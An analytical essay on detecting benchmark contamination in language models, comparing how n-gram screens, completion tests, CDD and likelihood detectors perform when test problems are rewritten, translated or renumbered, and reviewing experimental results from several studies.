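Suppose a model has trained on one version of the baker problem and the tester has only the published original. The table shows the results we would expect, based on how each detector works. For the completion test, the tester prompts the model with "A baker packs 96 rolls into", and the figures assume the best case for the tester, in which the model recites the rest of its training text.

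| Detector | Renamed | Reordered | Retold | Renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-gram screen | No match | Match | No match | Match |
| 13-gram screen | No match | No match | No match | No match |
| Completion test (ROUGE-L) | 0.70 | 0.46 | No stored text follows the prompt | 0.90 |
| Option test | Works if the options kept their wording | Works if the options kept their wording | Works if the options kept their wording | Usually fails, because new numbers need new options |
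| CDD | Peak only if the model recites one solution | Peak only if the model recites one solution | Peak only if the model recites one solution | Peak only if the model recites one solution, with the wrong answer |
| Likelihood detector | Weak signal | Weak signal | Little or no signal | Strongest signal |

The completion test relies on a stored continuation, which rewriting removes. A model that recites the tailor's text continues with "8 equal bags. How many socks are in each bag?", which shares seven words in order with the published ending and scores 0.70. A sensible guess can score higher than actual recall. The earlier continuation "8 boxes. How many rolls go in each box?" scored 0.84, and a model could write it without having seen the problem. In the reordered version, the text ends with "8 equal boxes", so the model has nothing further to recite.

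Golchin and Surdeanu's prompts have a further weakness because they name the dataset and the split, and contaminated training data may not include those labels. Lan and colleagues point out that a publisher who contaminates a model on purpose usually does so in fine-tuning, where the labels are easy to remove. A paraphrase on a web forum is also unlikely to name the benchmark it came from.

Whether an option test can detect training on rewritten problems depends on what the developer rewrote. Yang and colleagues made two sets of rephrased MMLU problems, one with only the question reworded and one with the answer options reworded too. The first set still contains the published wrong answers, so an option test could in principle detect that a model was trained on it. Rewording the options removes that evidence. In Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz, a model trained on a rewrite might even choose an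 altered version that happens to resemble that rewrite, which counts as a wrong answer.

Both recitation and CDD also depend on how often the same wording appeared in the training data. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* showed experimentally that a sequence has to appear a non-trivial number of times in the training data before a model memorises it verbatim. Ten identical copies of a solution provide that repetition, but if the ten solutions are worded differently, the model can still learn the answer even though each text appears only once per pass through the data.

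### What does CDD compare?

Rewriting should in theory affect CDD less than the other methods, because CDD gives the model the published question several times and compares the answers only with one another.

CDD never receives the variant of a problem, and its formula doesn't include the distance between the variant and the original. Yet in the case study in their DVD paper, Liang and colleagues say that CDD misses the problem about 16 students because its rewrite looks so different on the surface, and succeeds on the problem about five real numbers because the original and the variant look alike.

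Similarity between the questions could still matter indirectly, because a published question close to the one in the training data may be more likely to make the model recite the stored solution. But CDD detects the recitation itself. A developer could rewrite a question beyond recognition and still produce a peak if every version came with the same solution. Varying the solutions could avoid a peak even if the question barely changed.

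The five-number problem is also an odd example of success because its variant has a different answer, so a model that recited the variant's solution would get the benchmark problem wrong. One flagged problem isn't enough to tell whether CDD detected a recited solution with the wrong numbers or a short standard derivation that the model words the same way each time.

This also helps explain why Dong and colleagues found that CDD worked on variants. Each of their rephrased problems came with one new correct solution, and the models made up to 20 passes over the data. The formula that motivates this part of their method keeps the question the same and changes only the answer text. A model trained that way can learn to reproduce a fixed text, so its answers can still form a peak around the new solution. Their result therefore doesn't apply to training data in which the solutions vary.

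Dong and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT suggest that the wording of the prompt matters too. They reworked HumanEval by changing the function signatures, translating the requirements into German, French and Chinese, and replacing the example tests. For the newer of two ChatGPT versions, these changes reduced the share of problems that CDD flagged from 41 to 11 percent. ChatGPT's success rate also fell, from 72 to 47 percent, possibly because it had lost access to memorised solutions, because the new prompts were harder, or both.

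Sela gives an example of a model that trained on a problem but didn't reproduce the wording of its solution. In the problem, from GSM8K, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more, which leaves her with 29. Two versions of a 410-million-parameter model were trained on ten copies of the problem and its solution. The version with all its parameters updated gave the published solution word for word, in both greedy and sampled output. The version with only 0.2 percent updated wrote two different solutions in the GSM8K style, with the answers 42 and 38.

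The second model did learn from its training, since its loss, the average penalty for giving low probability to the training tokens, fell from 2.35 to 1.26. But across Sela's GSM8K runs, CDD rose above chance only when the loss fell below about 0.5. The crayon example is weak evidence about models that give the right answer in varying words, because this model got the answer wrong both times.

### Short answers and long solutions

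The answer to the baker problem is still 12 after rewriting, but matching the answer alone gives weak evidence of contamination because a capable model can solve the problem without having seen it. A match is evidence of exposure only to the extent that it is more likely with exposure than without. If an exposed model always answers 12 and an unexposed one does so 95 percent of the time, seeing "12" raises the odds of exposure by a factor of only 1.05. On a four-option question, a correct letter raises the odds by at most a factor of four, even if an unexposed model could only guess.

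*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, counts a training text as memorised if a prompt much shorter than the text can elicit it. A 100-token solution can meet that definition, but an answer of "12" can't, because any question that leads to it is longer than the answer.

Long solutions could provide much stronger evidence, but only if the model repeats them. Suppose a model knows that the answer is 12 and explains it in six steps, with three equally likely wordings for each step, any two of which differ by more than the edits CDD allows. There are then 3⁶, or 729, ways to write the solution. A given sample has a 1 in 729 chance of matching the greedy output's wording at every step, and the chance that at least one of 50 samples does is about 7 percent. CDD would usually report a peak of zero, even though every sample ends in 12.

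Written reasoning also hides recall in another way. A model that remembers the answer 12 can still write "96 divided by 8" first, and its output looks just like that of a model that calculated the answer. Lan and colleagues argue that training on a paraphrased problem creates a shortcut from the question's meaning to its answer, and that the reasoning masks this shortcut. They tested this by giving models progressively less of the reasoning before asking for the answer. The accuracy gap between contaminated and clean questions grew as the reasoning shrank, and was widest when there was none. The zero-reasoning probe they propose is based on this effect.

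When the models reasoned in full, by contrast, there was no statistically significant difference between their accuracy on the original problems and on renumbered versions. An observer who read only the complete solutions would therefore have no reason to suspect recall. The result also suggests that recall added little to the score in that setting, because the models solved the renumbered problems about as well by working them out.

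### Would a looser threshold help?

Accepting weaker matches helps detect rewritten copies only if they are still more similar to the original than unrelated text is, and often they aren't. An unrelated problem might read, "A farmer has 40 hens in 3 barns and buys 12 more. How many hens are there now?" It calls for addition, and the answer is 52. Its 18 words include "a", "how", "many" and "are" in the same order as in the baker problem, so its ROUGE-L score is 8/34, or 0.24. The mechanic version scores 0.06, so any threshold low enough to catch it also flags the hens problem.

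Shorter runs have the same problem. A 3-gram screen catches the tailor version, but partly because of the phrase "are in each", which appears in many other exercises. Yang and colleagues give an example of a much longer match between two MMLU questions in abstract algebra. Each question presents a pair of statements about groups and offers the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". The questions are about different facts, but a 10-gram screen flags them because their option lists match for 12 words in a row, counting the letters A to D. The GPT-3 team's rule of ignoring common sequences could remove some of these matches, but with very short runs it would also remove much of what a real rewrite still shares with the original.

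A tester with access to the training data can compare meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Yang and colleagues found that no single similarity cut-off suited every MMLU subject. At 0.8, the method worked for abstract algebra but had trouble spotting rewrites in sociology. At 0.4, it flagged many unrelated algebra questions because questions in that subject are so similar.

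They ran their comparison with a cut-off of 0.5. With one multilingual embedding model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99 for English rewrites in sociology and 0.11 in US history. For code, they needed cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.9 for two different embedding models. A tester who doesn't already know which items are rewrites has no obvious way to choose a cut-off. Embeddings are also unlikely to separate the baker problem with 96 rolls from the version with 90, since the two texts mean almost the same thing.

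Loosening CDD's threshold means raising α. Sela raised it from 0.05 to 0.20, which allows 20 edits per 100 tokens instead of 5. CDD's accuracy rose from 51 to 52 percent on the model with 0.2 percent of its parameters updated in training, and from 92 to 95 percent on the model with 6 percent updated, where CDD already worked. These models had trained on verbatim copies, and rewritten copies would hardly be easier to detect.

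A higher α causes more false alarms on problems that a model can solve. In the earlier example of a clean problem, the closest of the five samples was 9 edits away from the greedy output. Raising α to 0.20 lifts the limit from 3 edits to 12, which includes that sample, so the peak rises from 0 to 0.2 and CDD flags the problem. Sela's small models seldom wrote the same solution twice unless they had memorised it, so his experiments reveal little of this effect. A more capable model that words an easy calculation almost the same way each time would trigger many more false alarms.

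Code is especially prone to accidental detections. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and the published solution is one line that applies Python's built-in sum to a range. A good model may well write that line in nearly every sample, whatever it trained on. Yang and colleagues found a rewritten copy of this problem in CodeAlpaca, but its solution uses a loop. If a model trained on CodeAlpaca gave the one-line answer 50 times, CDD would correctly flag the problem as contaminated, but only by accident, because the model would not be reproducing the solution it had trained on.

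Dong and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of false alarm with 90 of the easiest problems from Codeforces, all newer than ChatGPT's training data. CDD flagged none of them. However, ChatGPT solved only 6 to 8 percent of these problems, compared with 61 to 72 percent of HumanEval, so the two sets differed in difficulty as well as in how likely ChatGPT was to have seen them. A better control would use new problems that the model solves about as often as it solves those in HumanEval.

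## How much detection is lost in controlled experiments?

The cleanest way to measure how much rewriting reduces detection is to train one model on verbatim copies of some test problems and another on rewritten copies, keep everything else the same, and run the detector on both. Few experimenters have done this, although Shilov and colleagues came close for a likelihood detector when they swapped tokens in planted copies. Most studies of whole benchmark problems include only one of these conditions, so the other result has to come from papers that used different models and training settings.

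### Detectors on models trained on rewrites

Liang and colleagues tested detectors on models trained only on GPT-4o's variants of Omni-MATH and SuperGPQA problems, each with its own solution. They fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A variant went into the training data only if GPT-4o judged it free of obvious errors and logically equivalent to the original. Each detector then scored the published problems.

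The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across the four Qwen models. "Full" means one training pass that updated all parameters, and "LoRA" means ten passes that trained a small set of added parameters. Loss is higher when the model assigns the published answer a lower probability, and embedding similarity compares answers by meaning.

| Detector | Omni-MATH, full | Omni-MATH, LoRA | SuperGPQA, full | SuperGPQA, LoRA |
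|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDD | 0.494–0.512 | 0.501–0.513 | 0.496–0.518 | 0.517–0.600 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.680–0.694 | 0.608–0.648 | 0.422–0.463 | 0.364–0.456 |
| Min-K% | 0.538–0.578 | 0.505–0.549 | 0.492–0.539 | 0.341–0.519 |
| Perplexity | 0.544–0.557 | 0.543–0.572 | 0.513–0.520 | 0.370–0.495 |
| Loss | 0.626–0.650 | 0.556–0.572 | 0.404–0.409 | 0.333–0.379 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.505–0.533 | 0.544–0.608 | 0.521–0.531 | 0.580–0.712 |

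In almost every setting, CDD did little better than guessing. Its best results came on SuperGPQA after ten passes, where the AUC was about 0.52 for the two smaller models, 0.58 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.60 for the largest.

Even 0.60 is a weak result. CDD's score for a problem is its peak, which is often zero, so many pairs of a contaminated and a clean problem end in a tie. A tie counts as half a correct ranking. If no clean problem has a peak above zero and a share q of the contaminated ones do, then

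AUC = q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

On that assumption, an AUC of 0.60 means that CDD found a peak in 20 percent of the contaminated problems. Its highest AUC on Omni-MATH, 0.513, means that it found a peak in fewer than 3 percent.

Min-K%++ looks much better on Omni-MATH, but on SuperGPQA its AUC stayed below 0.5 for every model size and both kinds of training. (The paper's text gives its lowest AUC as 0.278, but the lowest in the tables is 0.364, and the average of ten repeat runs on the same model agrees with the table.) Loss did even worse on SuperGPQA, with an AUC as low as 0.333. On Llama 3.1, too, the older detectors' results varied widely with the benchmark and the kind of training.

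An AUC of 0.333 means that the model usually gave higher probability to the clean problems' answers than to the contaminated ones'. A tester who knew this could reverse the detector and get 0.667, but would have no reason to do so with an unfamiliar model.

The contaminated and clean groups probably already differed before training, for example in subject, length or difficulty, since training on rewrites is unlikely to make problems less familiar than ones the model had never seen in any form. Fu and colleagues showed how strongly such differences can affect a likelihood detector. They took texts that a Pythia model had trained on from one source and texts it hadn't trained on from another, and measured perplexity over the first 200 tokens. The AUC depended mainly on which source was easier to predict, and was high when the training texts came from that source and low when they came from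 the other.

The perplexity and loss rows have a similar problem. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so sorting problems by either should give the same order and the same AUC. Yet for the smallest model on Omni-MATH after full fine-tuning, the AUC is 0.544 for perplexity and 0.626 for loss. The two rows must have been computed on different text or averaged differently. If the loss is summed over all tokens, for example, it also depends on answer length, and a length difference between the two groups could shift the AUC by itself.

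Running the detectors on the models before fine-tuning would have shown how much of each AUC came from the training. Without that check, Min-K%++'s AUC of 0.694 on Omni-MATH is as hard to interpret as its low scores on SuperGPQA. Part of that 0.694 may come from differences between the groups that happened to raise the score.

The tables also give no scores for models trained on verbatim copies, so it is hard to tell how much of CDD's failure comes from rewriting. When Sela trained his largest model on a single verbatim copy of each problem for three passes, CDD's accuracy was between 50 and 53 percent in all nine combinations of benchmark and training method. Its accuracy was still only 51 percent when he used ten verbatim copies of problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and updated all the parameters. CDD might therefore have failed on Liang and colleagues' one-pass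 models even if they had been trained on verbatim copies.

Likelihood detectors were more accurate on verbatim copies, so they could lose more accuracy. In the same model with all parameters updated, perplexity identified 77 percent of the MATH problems correctly after one verbatim copy and 98 percent after five. By comparison, the AUC of about 0.55 that Liang and colleagues report for perplexity on Omni-MATH does look like a substantial loss. But Sela used a much higher learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and measured the perplexity of the question, whereas Liang and colleagues measured that of the answer. The gap is therefore only a rough guide to how much detection is lost.

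### A variant with a different answer

Some of the problems that Liang and colleagues label as contaminated may have no equivalent copy in the training data. An example is the problem about five real numbers, where GPT-4o changed the sum from 8 to 10 and the sum of squares from 16 to 20. For any sum S and any sum of squares Q, the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before gives this limit on the largest number e:

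e ≤ (S + 2√(5Q − S²)) / 5.

For the original, 5Q − S² is 80 − 64 = 16, so the maximum is (8 + 8)/5 = 16/5. The other four numbers are then 6/5 each, which gives the right sum and sum of squares. For the variant, 5Q − S² is 100 − 100 = 0, so the maximum is 10/5 = 2.

The variant also has only one solution. If the five numbers have sum 10 and their squares have sum 20, then the sum of (xᵢ − 2)² is 20 − 4 × 10 + 5 × 4 = 0. Squares of real numbers can't be negative, so each term is zero and all five numbers equal 2, which leaves nothing to maximise.

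The new numbers therefore remove the difficulty as well as changing the answer. In the original, the solver has to balance one large number against four smaller ones, but in the variant the solver only has to notice that the numbers average 2 and their squares average 4, so the numbers must all be equal. Totals of 10 and 25 would have kept the task intact, because they multiply every number in the original solution by 1.25 and give a maximum of 4.

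GPT-4o should have rejected this variant, since it was checking whether the two problems were logically equivalent and shared the same core solution space. But the instructions for writing variants called for new numbers and updated derivations, which encouraged changes that the check was supposed to exclude. Comparing the two final answers would have been a simple way to find such cases.

The benchmark still labels the original problem as contaminated, although the variant reveals neither its answer nor much of the method. Flagging this problem counts as a correct detection, as it does for CDD and embedding similarity in the paper's case study, and not flagging it counts as a miss.

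We can estimate what such labels do to an AUC. Suppose a share w of the problems labelled contaminated look just like clean ones to the detector, and the detector has an AUC of A on the rest. The measured AUC is then

(1 − w) × A + w × 0.5.

With A = 0.80 and w = 0.25, this comes to 0.725. Faulty labels of this kind pull a good score towards 0.5, so the benchmark probably understates how well some detectors work. But they can't explain CDD's results on Omni-MATH, because 96 percent of the labels would have to be wrong to lower an AUC from 0.80 to 0.512. They also can't push an AUC below 0.5, so the low scores on SuperGPQA need another explanation.

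We can't tell from one bad variant how common the problem is. Recounting the results separately for variants with unchanged answers and for the rest would show whether detectors do better on true rewrites.

### Trained on the original, tested on the rewrite

Lan and colleagues controlled their rewrites more tightly. They had GPT-4o rewrite 500 training problems from GSM8K and 700 from MATH, telling it to change the people, objects and sentence structure but keep every number and copy every mathematical expression character by character. They then tested models whose developers had trained them on the originals.

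The completion test was run on Qwen2.5-Math with 16 attempts per question, and a likelihood test called DPCC was run on both Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math. DPCC makes altered versions of each problem and counts how many have a lower loss than the original. If fewer than a tenth do, DPCC treats the problem's exact wording as unusually familiar to the model. The benchmark's score is the share of problems that meet this criterion, and DPCC classifies the benchmark as contaminated if the score is above 0.85.

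| Test | Model | Benchmark | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, ROUGE-L | Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 0.551 | 0.213 |
| Completion, ROUGE-L | Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 0.621 | 0.267 |
| Completion, right answer in 16 attempts | Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 39.8% | 17.6% |
| Completion, right answer in 16 attempts | Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 38.6% | 19.1% |
| DPCC | Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 0.420 | 0.062 |
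| DPCC | Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 0.730 | 0.191 |
| DPCC | DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | 0.052 | 0.028 |
| DPCC | DeepSeek-Math | MATH | 0.366 | 0.104 |

Paraphrasing cut the ROUGE-L scores by more than half, to about the level that text unrelated to the benchmark can reach. For example, the hens problem scored 0.24 against the unrelated baker problem. Keeping the best of 16 attempts also raises the score whether or not the model remembers anything. A completion score for problems the model had never seen would show whether 0.213 still reflects some memorization, but Lan and colleagues don't give one.

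The share of right answers fell by about half, to 17.6 percent on GSM8K. This is still high for a model given less than half of the question. Many GSM8K answers are small whole numbers, so some of the right answers could be lucky guesses over 16 attempts. The paraphrases also keep the original numbers, and those in the opening may be enough for the model to recall the problem it trained on. Without results on new problems, there is no way to separate lucky guesses from recall.

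DPCC missed the contamination even in the original wording. None of its scores reached the 0.85 threshold, although the developers of both models say they trained on these problems. Lan and colleagues point out that a lower threshold might catch some of the originals. A threshold of 0.3, for example, would flag three of the four and none of the paraphrases. It would still miss GSM8K in DeepSeek-Math. The original scored 0.052 there, lower than the GSM8K paraphrases in Qwen2.5-Math, so rewriting could hardly reduce detection further.

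Because these models trained on the published wording, the results are only indirect evidence about models trained on rewrites. A model trained on rewrites may have trained on each version only a few times and may have no single text to reproduce, so its detection rate could be even lower. But fine-tuning on rewrites just before release may leave stronger traces than pretraining on a web page does, which could make detection easier.

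Lan and colleagues could have run the direct test on the two models they fine-tuned on paraphrases, but for those models they report only the results of their new method, the zero-reasoning probe.

Fu and colleagues cite studies in which deliberate rewriting made many probability-based detectors ineffective. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes evidence from surface wording as fragile when benchmark items are rephrased or translated.

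### Why did CDD work on variants in 2024?

Dong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about CDD, writing that it was the only method to remain robust under "implicit contamination", their name for training on variants of test problems. Their overall AUCs combine verbatim copies with variants, so they don't measure this robustness directly. For variants alone, the paper has a graph and a short description of it.

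The claim is also broader than the test, because Dong and colleagues say that variants can include translations, versions with added explanations, and alternative solutions, but they tested only rephrased problems, each with one new solution. ChatGPT wrote most of these solutions, and people working with ChatGPT wrote about 10 percent. One solution per problem gave the model a fixed text to memorise. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write four variants of each problem, each with its own solution, so their models were less likely to settle on one wording.

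Dong and colleagues also trained their models much more intensely than Liang and colleagues did. They used learning rates of 0.001, 0.0002 and 0.00000004, and in some runs the leaked problems were the only training data. In one setting, the share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 22 to 93 percent over 20 passes. Liang and colleagues appear to have used a learning rate of 0.00001 (the paper prints it as "1e5", without the minus sign), which is 100 and 20 times lower than Dong and colleagues' two higher rates.

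A larger model can start to repeat itself quickly under such training. Dong and colleagues compared pairs of sampled answers from CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter code model, and found that 0.35 percent of the pairs were identical before the model was trained on HumanEval. After one pass over the verbatim problems, the share was more than 20 times higher. So although CDD failed after one pass in Liang and colleagues' experiments, we should not expect it to fail that way on every model of that size. The lower learning rate, the different problems and the rewriting could all have contributed to the failure.

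Sela offers another explanation for why CDD results differ, arguing that they depend on how many parameters the training can change. A common LoRA setting, rank 8, trains about 4 million parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model but only 98,000 in his smallest model. With ten copies of each GSM8K problem, CDD began to work in his experiments when LoRA trained millions of parameters. After 3 passes it worked only in the largest of his three models, but after 20 passes its accuracy also reached 64 percent in the smallest model and 77 percent in the middle one. Longer training could partly make up for having few trainable parameters. In the largest model, CDD's accuracy at rank 8 rose from chance after 3 passes to 92 percent after 20.

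This doesn't explain Liang and colleagues' results, though. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model at rank 8 for ten passes, and CDD's AUC on Omni-MATH was still only 0.513. Having enough trainable parameters may be necessary for CDD to work, but it can't be sufficient.

The type of problem could matter too. On Sela's largest model, with ten verbatim copies and all parameters updated, CDD was 96 percent accurate on GSM8K, 72 percent on HumanEval and 51 percent on MATH. Perplexity was at least 98 percent accurate on all three. Sela doesn't know why CDD's accuracy varied so much, but suggests the length and regularity of the answers may play a part. MATH solutions average 193 tokens, about twice as many as those in GSM8K. Omni-MATH also consists of competition problems, so CDD might do badly on it even with verbatim copies. Dong and colleagues tested CDD on GSM8K and HumanEval, the two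 benchmarks where it did better in Sela's experiment.

Another important difference is how the studies chose their clean examples. Dong and colleagues took contaminated examples from fine-tuned models and clean examples from the same models before any fine-tuning. CDD could therefore score well just by distinguishing a fine-tuned model's answers from those of the original model. Fine-tuning on almost any narrow set of solutions could make a model's answers more uniform, for example by teaching it a fixed format. In the studies by Sela and by Liang and colleagues, CDD had the harder task of separating contaminated problems from clean ones within a single fine-tuned model.

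It isn't clear how much this helped CDD. After Sela fine-tuned all the parameters of his largest model, the average peak was 0.34 for contaminated GSM8K problems and stayed at zero for clean ones, so fine-tuning alone didn't create peaks on the clean problems. A 7-billion-parameter model might behave differently because it can solve more of the clean problems and may solve them the same way each time. Dong and colleagues could have checked this by running CDD on problems they had left out of the fine-tuning.

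The 2024 result therefore supports CDD only for heavy training on one fixed alternative solution. An experimenter could test CDD more fully by training the same model separately on verbatim copies, rewrites with one fixed solution, and rewrites with varied solutions, then comparing CDD's results on problems inside and outside the training set.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning training after contamination makes the contamination harder to detect.

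### Verbatim copies in ordinary training data

All of these fine-tuning experiments expose a model to test problems much more heavily than a web crawl usually does. With ordinary pretraining data, detection is often poor even for verbatim copies.

In a TU Wien thesis, *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, Mathis (2025) tested this with MathCONTA, a set of 100 mathematics problems. Fifty of them appear word for word, with solutions, in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages used for pretraining. The other fifty are not in that collection. Mathis took them from printed German textbooks, wrote or adapted them himself, or found them in online posts from after 2024. Both halves contain the same mix of word problems, contest problems and forum questions. The four models he tested, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, had all been trained on OpenWebMath at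 least once.

Mathis used 70 of the problems to choose the best settings for each detector and the other 30 to test it. A detector that always gives the same verdict would be right half the time. Over all four models, Min-K% was right 56 percent of the time, a completion test that starts from 20 random points in the text was right 53 percent, and CDD was right 48 percent. None of the detectors was significantly better than guessing.

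Testing each model separately didn't help. The best accuracy was 63 percent, for Min-K% on two of the models and for a second likelihood detector on one of them. On one of those models, Min-K% had averaged 74 percent while Mathis was choosing its settings, which suggests that part of its apparent accuracy came from fitting a small sample. Combining six detectors by vote gave between 40 and 57 percent. CDD often couldn't distinguish contaminated problems from clean ones, because the models' answers varied so much that the peak was zero for both.

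The experiment is too small to rule out a weak effect. With 30 test problems, the 95 percent confidence interval for an accuracy of 63 percent runs from 47 to 80 percent. The combined result for Min-K% has a narrower interval, from 48 to 64 percent, but it comes from the same 30 problems run through four models, so the 120 verdicts aren't fully independent. Still, the results make it unlikely that any of these detectors comes close to the accuracy that perplexity had in Sela's fine-tuning experiments.

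The problems that MathCONTA labels as clean may also include some that the models saw in rewritten form during training. Mathis searched OpenWebMath for exact matches to these problems, and he notes that the search could have missed paraphrased versions. If it did, contaminated and clean problems would be harder to tell apart. The use of printed sources and newly written problems makes this unlikely for most of the set.

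Fu and colleagues' near-chance results on pretraining data come from far more texts, though these were general training texts, not benchmark problems. For scientific papers, Pythia's average perplexity was 7.9 on texts in its training set and 8.0 on texts outside it. Individual texts varied by nearly 4 points in either direction, so a difference this small can't show whether the model trained on a particular text. The highest AUC on any of the four pretraining sets in their main table was 0.59, for a measure of how many tokens the model ranked among its 25 most likely. The pattern was the same for Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

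A detector with an AUC of 0.51 on verbatim pretraining data is already close to chance, so rewriting the problems can't lower its performance much further. The large losses in experiments matter most where detectors work on verbatim text, such as when a developer fine-tunes a model on test problems or when a benchmark appears many times in the pretraining data.

Fine-tuning didn't guarantee detection in Fu and colleagues' tests either. The best detector had an AUC of 0.64 on a set of chat conversations and 0.60 on one set of medical texts. On another medical set, perplexity almost perfectly separated the texts the model had trained on (average 1.4) from the rest (average 3.0). The AUC was 0.63 when Fu and colleagues measured only the first 50 tokens of each text, 0.95 for the first 100 and 0.99 for the first 200. They explain that each example began with the prompt, which the model read during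 fine-tuning but did not learn to produce.

In fine-tuning, a benchmark question often serves as the prompt, and the solution is the text the model learns. A tester who measures only the likelihood of the question may therefore miss contamination that the likelihood of the solution would reveal. But the published solution doesn't help if the developer trained on a rewritten one, because the tester doesn't have the text the model learned.

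## Does training on rewritten copies still raise scores?

A copy that escapes every detector matters only if training on it changes the score. In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on rewritten copies of three entire test sets, then tested the models on the published problems. They showed that this training can change scores a great deal.

| Benchmark | Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
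| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

After training on rewritten copies, the 13B models scored about as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which solved 67.0 percent of HumanEval. Training on the published wording raised scores to 100 percent on all three benchmarks. Training on rewritten copies produced 93 percent of that gain for Llama 2 13B on GSM8K, about two thirds for both models tested on MMLU and for CodeLlama 13B, and just over half for CodeLlama 7B.

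The MMLU figures in the table are for copies that reworded both the question and the answer options. When the copies kept the published options, the 13B model scored 89.9 percent, so the exact wording of the options raised its score slightly.

These results are an upper limit. The MMLU models trained on the copies for 16 passes, far more exposure than a stray web page would give. The copies also covered every problem in each test set, so the experiment had no unexposed problems for comparison and can't show whether the models had memorized several thousand answers or become better at the subjects.

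### Copies in another language

Translated copies can raise scores too, as Spanish MMLU problems did for Llama 3 8B. Yang and colleagues translated the MMLU questions and options into Chinese, and the 13B model trained on them scored 80.9 percent on the English version. For HumanEval, they translated the Python solutions into other programming languages. CodeLlama 13B's score rose from 36.0 to 48.2 percent after training on C alone, and to 67.1 percent after training on C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java together.

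Yao and colleagues tried seven languages, including Spanish, on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC Challenge (science questions) and MathQA (mathematics problems). The table gives English scores in percent for the least and most effective language.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | Least effective translation | Most effective translation | Verbatim English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
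| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 63.8 | 65.3 (German) | 80.6 (Spanish) | 98.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | ARC Challenge | 60.8 | 46.2 (Korean) | 79.9 (Italian) | 91.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | MathQA | 42.0 | 81.7 (Korean) | 95.1 (French) | 97.8 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | MMLU | 60.1 | 62.0 (Korean) | 77.5 (Spanish) | 97.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | ARC Challenge | 64.2 | 52.6 (Korean) | 84.0 (Chinese) | 97.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | MathQA | 39.0 | 77.0 (Japanese) | 90.4 (French) | 95.6 |

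MathQA gained by far the most, probably because translation leaves numerals unchanged. The baker problem in Korean still contains 96 and 8, which may be enough for a model to recognise it. On ARC Challenge, half of the 14 translated versions lowered the model's score. Yao and colleagues suspect that the translations, which Llama 3 8B wrote, were poor. Training on European languages generally carried over to English better than training on Asian ones.

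In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on English training questions mixed with Arabic translations of 0, 10, 50 or 100 percent of the test items. Each increase in the share of translated items raised English MMLU accuracy in all four models. Going from none of the translated items to all of them raised accuracy from 57.7 to 69.0 percent for Mistral 7B, from 33.2 to 43.1 for Llama 3.2 1B, from 55.3 to 58.1 for Qwen3 1.7B and from 22.0 to 28.4 for Gemma 3 1B. The two English-only detectors they tried mostly missed the exposure.

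Those gains may not all come from the test items. Each increase in exposure also made the training set larger, and Abbas and colleagues did not run a comparison with Arabic translations of other questions. Gemma started below the 25 percent expected from guessing on a four-option test, so part of its rise could come from practice with the format. On XQuAD, where the model must find the answer in a given passage, two models improved, Qwen's scores went up and down, and Mistral's collapsed at full exposure. Training on an XQuAD question helps less because the passage already contains the answer.

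### What the Olmo 3 search counted

All of these experimenters planted the copies themselves. To find out how many copies occur naturally, Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for texts similar in meaning to test problems. They compared each problem's embedding with those of the texts they searched, and ranked the texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For each MBPP and Codeforces problem, they took 100 close matches from each of five training datasets. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each match was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the matches that Flash flagged.

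A match counted if it posed the same task, posed a more general task that includes it, or supplied the key insight for solving it. This definition covers much more than rewritten copies. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type. In 63 percent of the Codeforces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differed but the same algorithm solved both. Near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations into another human or programming language made up only about 27 percent of the Codeforces pairs and 30 percent of the MBPP pairs.

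One MBPP problem, for example, is to find the largest excess of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second, so a standard method, Kadane's algorithm, solves both. A programmer who learned that method from the list problem would be unlikely to say they had already seen the MBPP problem.

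The figures of 100 percent for MBPP and 75.9 percent for Codeforces therefore don't mean that Olmo 3 trained on rewrites of nearly every problem. They are also shares of problems with at least one duplicate, so false alarms can inflate them. In a check against human labels, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. If those errors were independent, checking 100 unrelated pairs would produce at least one false alarm 99 percent of the time.

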